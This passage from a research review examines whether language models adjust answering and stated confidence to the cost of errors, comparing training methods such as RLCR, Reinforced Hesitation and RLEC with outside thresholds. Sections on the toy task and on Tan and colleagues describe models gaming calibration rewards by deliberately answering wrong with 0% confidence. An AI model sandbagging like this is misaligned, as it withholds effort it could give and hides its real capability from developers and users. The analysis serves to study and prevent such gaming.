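| Tulu 3 8B | 0.030 → 0.048 → 0.053 | 5% → 6% → 5% | 0.19 → 0.25 → 0.27 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.001 → 0.005 → 0.006 | 3% → 3% → 5% | 0.10 → 0.24 → 0.27 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.022 → 0.027 → 0.035 | 7% → 12% → 10% | 0.16 → 0.25 → 0.23 |

Overconfidence rose in all four families during preference optimisation, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. The models' probabilities became more extreme, but their ability to separate right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. Moon could remove most of the added miscalibration by rescaling each version's probabilities with a single number. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

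Inflated confidence makes answering look worthwhile at higher penalties, which is one way training could weaken a penalty's effect. But the other two columns don't fit the simple explanation that later training removes a response to the threshold. Responsiveness was already close to zero after supervised fine-tuning, and it rose slightly at every later stage. Abstention didn't fall steadily in any family. Scores under the stated rule also improved during preference optimisation, although they remained below zero.

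These small models had no strong response to the threshold before reinforcement learning, so the training can't have removed one. Ge and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect of preference optimisation or reinforcement learning on choices between lotteries, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may cause most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. Perhaps the written examples that models learn from rarely show someone changing a decision because a penalty changed, but neither study checked this.

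The stage comparisons are observational too. Each stage changes the data, the objective and the total amount of training at once, and the four families share some of their data. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same questions, with and without a penalty that affects the reward. The binary-reward argument explains why models shouldn't be expected to learn a threshold that depends on the penalty, but without that comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the behaviour in RiskEval it accounts for.

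### Training for calibration

Developers can also train a model to report accurate confidence. This should leave the stated number insensitive to the penalty as well, for a better reason. Damani and colleagues propose one such method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, its reward is the ordinary 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

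- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct,
- −q² if it is wrong.

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score, the best report is q = p. The first term, p², also rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be correct. At p = 0.8, reporting 80% earns 0.64 on average. Lowering the report to 29%, the cost-adjusted figure for λ = 10 in the earlier table, earns only 0.38. The reward doesn't depend on the stated penalty, so training discourages this adjustment at every λ.

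The choice of scoring rule matters because the model controls its answer as well as its confidence. Damani and colleagues compared the squared error with a logarithmic score on a toy task in which the model predicts which of several options comes next. With the squared error, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic score, it soon learned to name an option that didn't exist and report 0% confidence nearly every time, which gave it almost perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

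When the reward is correctness plus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an honest attempt. An honest report on an answer with a 34.4% chance of being correct earns about −0.30 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. If the reward instead subtracts the squared error, the honest answer earns an average of 0.344², or about +0.12, so trying is better. Because only the scoring rule differed, the result is causal evidence that the reward can determine whether a model makes a serious attempt at all. The task didn't include stated penalties, so the result isn't evidence about their effect.

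*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) prevents a model from improving its reward by answering badly on purpose. The model answers first, and reinforcement learning then applies only to the confidence it states for that fixed answer. The reward depends on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was correct, and is designed to favour high confidence only where the answer is likely to be right. The reward doesn't account for the consequences of an error for a later user either.

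Successful calibration training would therefore produce the desirable kind of cost-insensitive confidence, which is accurate at every penalty. It can't explain why most of RiskEval's models reported flat confidence across penalties on HLE, because the confidence they stated was far from accurate.

RLCR also doesn't teach a model when to abstain. If an abstention counts as an incorrect answer with 0% confidence, it earns 0, while an answer with probability p of being correct earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly. An answer with a 20% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.04, which is less than the 0.2 it would earn under the binary reward but still more than abstaining. A model trained this way could correctly report 20% confidence and still answer, even when the prompt says that a mistake will lose 100 points.

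## What makes a model respond to the cost of errors?

A model's answers can be made to depend on the cost of errors either by a program outside the model that compares the model's confidence with the threshold for answering, or by training in which a wrong answer loses more reward than an abstention. Stating the penalty in the prompt works only occasionally. On GPQA, Mohamadi and colleagues saw GPT-4o's abstention rate rise from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of λ = 100, but on medical exam questions none of their 11 models ever abstained.

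An outside program leaves the model unchanged, so one model can serve users who face different penalties for errors. Training instead teaches the model to account for the penalty in its own decisions. Researchers have done this fairly easily by training a separate model for each penalty, but have found it much harder to train one model that responds to a penalty or threshold stated in its prompt.

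### A threshold outside the model

Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence of RiskEval's models. In Moon's method, the model has to answer every question. A program then converts P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, into an estimated chance that the answer is correct, and releases the answer only if that estimate exceeds the threshold.

The conversion relies on answers that someone has already graded. For example, if only 60% of the graded answers with a P(True) near 0.9 are right, the program converts 0.9 to 60%. Raising the threshold can only remove answers, but the answers the program still releases may lose points.

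Moon compared this method with the prompt line that told models to reply with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows averages across the 12 versions of small open models on 500 questions. Gains are the points per question above the score from always abstaining, where a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold. "Perfect selection" means releasing every correct answer and no wrong ones.

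| Threshold | Answered, abstention line | Answered, outside threshold | Gain, abstention line | Gain, outside threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because it released many more answers. At 75%, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At 90%, the outside threshold achieved almost none of the possible gain, because P(True) identified too few answers that were nearly certain to be right.

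These figures are also somewhat favourable, because the graded answers came from the same question sets as the test. When Moon learned the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of the answers at the 75% threshold and scored 0.071 below always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the released answers must have been right. When the conversion was learned on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm. The program then beat always abstaining by 0.104 at the 50% threshold and roughly matched it at 75%.

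The method doesn't need many graded answers. At the 75% threshold, OLMo 3 7B lost 0.042 points per question on the penalty scale when Moon used 100 graded answers, but gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540. With unconverted P(True), it lost 0.887. The method changes which answers reach the user, but not the model's stated confidence.

### One model for each penalty

Reinforced Hesitation, a training method from Mohamadi and colleagues, changes only the reward. A correct answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −λ. At each step, the method takes a batch of problems, adds an instruction that permits abstaining and has the model write eight replies to each. It then grades the replies and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. With λ = 0, this is close to ordinary binary-reward training. With a higher λ, the model gets the most reward by following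 the answer threshold.

They trained five copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each with a different penalty for wrong answers, on the harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they trained another copy with an RLCR-style reward, which teaches a model to state accurate confidence, and applied the answer threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows how each approach did on 2,538 problems.

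| Penalty λ | Reinforced Hesitation: right | Wrong | Declined | RLCR with threshold: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

Raising λ from 0 to 10 in training cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention to 34.4%. Training at λ = 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and lowered correct answers by less than one point. But the λ = 10 model gave 25.6 points fewer correct answers than the λ = 0 model, and 8.7 points fewer wrong ones. If it could otherwise have answered as well as the λ = 0 model, about 75% of the answers it withheld would have been right. That is well below the 90.9% chance of being right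 that justifies answering at λ = 10, so withholding them was reasonable on average.

At a penalty of λ = 10, the model trained for that penalty scored 0.392 points per problem, compared with −0.202 for the λ = 0 model. At λ = 2 and λ = 5, a model trained for a neighbouring penalty did slightly better than the one trained for that penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report and to measure its performance, so the scores may be slightly too high.

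Reinforced Hesitation can fail at high penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell from about 15% to under 2%, and the models declined 60% to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easy ones. At a penalty of 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle.

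The threshold at λ = 20 is 95.2%, so a model that is right less often than that early in training earns more by always abstaining. Once it does, all its replies earn the same reward, and training has no better reply to reinforce. This probably explains the collapse, and Moon cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues that describes a similar one. The λ = 10 model nearly collapsed too. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but only 10% by step 300.

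Reinforced Hesitation trains models to decide whether to answer, but they never state a confidence, so the results don't show whether their stated confidence would change too. It also requires a separate model for each penalty, though Mohamadi and colleagues were able to use several together. They queried the λ = 10 model first, then went down through the lower penalties until one model answered. On MATH, this got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. But 10.0% of its answers were wrong, almost as many as with the λ = 0 model alone, because the λ = 0 model answered whatever the others had declined.

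### Why the trained decision did better at λ = 10

In theory, Reinforced Hesitation leads to the same decisions as a threshold on perfectly calibrated confidence, but at λ = 10 it scored 0.186 points more per problem than the RLCR-style model. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that learning whether an answer's probability of being correct is above a single threshold is easier than estimating that probability exactly.

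Part of the gap seems to come from slightly low confidence figures. When the penalty rose from 5 to 10, the threshold rose from 83.3% to 90.9% and removed another 41.4% of the RLCR-style model's answers. The table implies that about 92% of the removed answers were right, so they were still worth giving. Stating 90% confidence for these answers, only two percentage points below their accuracy, would have been enough to reject them all. Giving them would have added about 0.06 points per problem, a third of the gap.

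Coarse confidence figures may also explain why the RLCR-style model gave almost the same answers at λ = 2 and λ = 5. It seems to have almost never stated a confidence between 67% and 83%, the thresholds for those two values of λ.

### One model for every penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH, drawing the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

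A model that ignores the stated penalty effectively trains on the average penalty, and their results suggest that it loses little by doing so. The separate models, each scored at its own penalty, averaged 0.682 across the five penalties. The λ = 2 model alone averaged 0.654 across the same five. Learning to adapt to the prompt would therefore have gained only about 0.03 points per problem, a weak incentive compared with learning to solve more problems.

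Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had less success with a method they call Explicit Risk Thresholding. (This is a different team from the two Wu-led groups above.) For each training problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording. The training reward followed the stated rule, so a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t).

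Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME. The model abstained more as training went on, but by about the same amount at every threshold t. It even declined questions at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

### How training can erase the threshold

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. Explicit Risk Thresholding uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several replies to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or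 discourages each reply.

Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and the other four are abstentions. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and each abstention +1. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The average is now −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between the two penalties and the advantages are again −1 and +1.

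The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only if a group of replies contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He et al. found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Using 16 replies per prompt instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. In the example, a wrong answer's advantage is then −0.5 at t = 0.5 and −4.5 at t = 0.9. But this creates another problem, because prompts with high thresholds can now dominate training. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, which gives

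- (1 − t)^b for a correct answer,
- −t(1 − t)^(b−1) for a wrong answer,
- 0 for an abstention.

With b = 0, these are the original rewards. With b = 1, a correct answer at t = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. This rescaling doesn't change the best decision at any threshold. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the thresholds have a strong effect early on and the updates become more stable later.

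He and colleagues used RLEC to train Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and reading questions, with thresholds from 0% to 90%, and tested it on eight question sets. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, average abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and the average accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained on the same data with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the threshold. When they put the division back into RLEC, the response to the threshold disappeared, which is good causal evidence for their explanation.

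The gradual change in b seems less important. Versions with b fixed at 0 or 0.5 also learned to respond to the threshold and scored slightly higher on the pooled test questions (0.222 compared with 0.214). He and colleagues preferred the gradual change because it kept accuracy without abstention a little higher. They trained each version only once, so these small differences may be due to chance.

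The missing division can't explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded weakly, because their variant of GRPO already leaves it out. Shorter training is one possible reason, since their model trained for 150 steps, while RLEC's settings imply nearly 600. The MATH model was also right on about 88% of problems before it learned to abstain, which left few problems where the penalty should change its decision.

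### How well RLEC follows the threshold

RLEC's average accuracy at a 90% threshold is 81%, which is too low. Most of the shortfall comes from questions about obscure facts. For the 4B model, He and colleagues averaged the gap between the threshold and the accuracy of its answers, counting only cases where accuracy fell below the threshold. The average gap was 38 percentage points on SimpleQA and 26 on AA-Omniscience, but at most 1 point on GSM8K, MATH and HotpotQA, a reading-based question set. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base also scored lower on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience than it would have by always abstaining.

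He and colleagues also compared RLEC with applying an outside threshold to an RLCR model's stated confidence. For a threshold t, they scored a correct answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t, then averaged the scores over thresholds from 0 to 90%. RLCR scored higher with the 4B model, 0.235 to 0.214, and RLEC scored higher with the 30B model, 0.261 to 0.236. Both methods kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Neither method was clearly better over this range of thresholds.

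RLEC allows finer adjustments than RLCR. On AIME problems, the RLEC model's abstention rate rose fairly steadily as He and colleagues raised the threshold one percentage point at a time, up to 95%, although the model was trained only on thresholds up to 90%. The RLCR model stated confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so it made identical decisions at many of those thresholds. But a 95% threshold corresponds to a penalty of only 19, and RLEC hasn't been tested at the penalty of 100 used in RiskEval.

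RLEC changes the model's decision without requiring a confidence figure. Its prompts always state a threshold in the same wording, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way would respond to the same rule written as a point penalty.

### Learning the wording

Moon's training experiments show why the wording matters. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions with written examples of the right decision about whether to answer. When the threshold was 50% or 90%, the examples answered only if the model's converted P(True) was above it. When there was no rule, or an instruction never to abstain, the examples always answered.

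| Stated threshold | In training? | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 17% |
| 50% | Yes | 31% |
| 60% | No | 4% |
| 75% | No | 1% |
| 90% | Yes | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at a 30% threshold than at 50%, the opposite of what the rule requires. Above 50%, it answered almost nothing. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt at the 75% threshold, the share of questions answered rose from 1% to over 90%. When Moon restated the rule as point penalties equivalent to thresholds of 50% to 80%, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty rose. The model had learned something about its training prompts, but not a general rule for weighing errors.

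Training on four thresholds, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and its decisions were almost always consistent across thresholds. At the untrained thresholds of 40% and 60%, it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining, but at 75% it did no better. The request for a short reply still raised the share of questions answered back to 93%. Moon ran this version once and trained it on 50% more examples, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

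Results also differed between models. After training on only the 50% and 90% thresholds, Qwen2.5-7B scored +0.088 at the untrained 75% threshold, up from −0.054 before training. Like RLEC, this training targets the decision rather than the stated confidence.

### Training the number instead

After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues removed the threshold from the prompt. They had the model state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded that number for how well it would serve users at every possible threshold. At threshold t, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 2t − 1. Users with thresholds up to q accept the answer, and the others abstain. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is

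- 2q − q² if the answer is correct,
- −q² if it is wrong.

This equals RLCR's reward, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². The training therefore accounts for every threshold but teaches the model to state one number for all of them. The method changes the stated number directly, but it changes the decision only if an outside program applies the user's threshold.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, this training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.79 to 0.90 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The published figures imply that with a 50% threshold and a penalty of 1, the average score rose from −0.25 to +0.18.

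Wu and colleagues then tested the same model, trained only on maths, on SimpleQA. They describe calibration as a transferable skill, which is partly right. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, so the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly. With a 50% threshold it would have scored about −0.40, up from −0.80 but still worse than if a user had rejected every answer.

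They also tried using a critic's prediction as the confidence estimate, in place of the confidence the model states. A critic is a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward a reply will get. On BeyondAIME, the critic's prediction was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with a calibration error of 0.06 compared with 0.18. On SimpleQA it was worse, at 0.67 compared with 0.46. An outside program can compare the critic's prediction with the threshold, but this doesn't change the stated confidence or the model's decision.

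Moon trained models' stated confidence using converted P(True) as the target. This mostly failed on OLMo 3 7B, which stated 29% for nearly every answer after two of three training runs. Qwen2.5-7B learned to state 14 different values, and applying a 75% threshold to these values gained 0.074 points per question.

### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The toy task described earlier showed that rewarding answers and confidence together can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose and report 0% confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when this strategy earns a higher reward.

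Consider RLCR's reward with the squared error counted twice. A correct answer with confidence q earns 1 − 2(1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −2q². If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports q = p, its average reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

An honest attempt has a negative average score whenever p, the probability that the answer is correct, is below one half. At p = 0.3, it scores −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. If the squared error is counted only once, the honest attempt scores 0.09 on average.

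Tan and colleagues set three conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way:

- As confidence rises, a correct answer earns more and a wrong answer earns less.
- For any chance of being correct, reporting that chance earns the highest average reward.
- If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward rises with its chance of being correct.

The third condition is the one the doubled penalty breaks. If the first two hold, we can test the third by checking whether a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence a model can report. With the doubled penalty, a correct answer reported at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails this test. With the single penalty, both earn 0, so it passes.

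The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with different rewards, on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the passages needed to answer them.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
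| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, in which gaming raises the expected reward only when the chance of being correct is low. On a set of hard maths problems, accuracy under both of the last two rewards fell to almost zero. The doubled penalty did almost no damage on an easier maths set, so a developer who tested only there could have missed the problem.

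Developers can still give extra weight to high penalties. Tan and colleagues prove that a weighted average of the answer-or-abstain reward over thresholds satisfies the conditions if the weights are positive and the average is finite. One such reward has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score, which penalises overconfidence heavily. But meeting the conditions only removes the incentive to answer wrongly. Training with this reward gave 33% accuracy on the easier questions in the hard maths set, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

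A sound joint reward changes only the confidence a model states, and the decision still depends on a separate threshold. If the model can game the reward, its answers change too, because it stops trying on questions it might have got right.

### Betting as a measure of confidence

Asking a model to bet is another way to find out how confident it is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition they only predicted "yes" or "no", and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency at even odds, from a starting balance of a million.

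| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Larger bets went with more accurate predictions, so the size of a bet gave information about accuracy that a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't. Some of this pattern may come from the order of the rounds. After each of the four rounds, the models learned which predictions had been right, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their money also grew, to an average of 6.7 million, so they could afford larger bets as their accuracy improved. The order of the rounds can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the predictions with the largest bets were right more often than the last round's average.

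Betting didn't clearly improve the predictions. Overall accuracy was 81.5% with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance with only nine runs in each condition. Todasco also didn't ask for a probability, so the study can't show whether bets are more informative than stated confidence. Even if they are, someone would need graded examples to convert a bet of 40,000 into a probability before comparing it with an answer threshold.

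The models bet on other models' answers, could not abstain, and always faced the same odds. The experiment therefore tests a new way of expressing confidence, not whether a stated probability or a decision to answer responds to the cost of errors.
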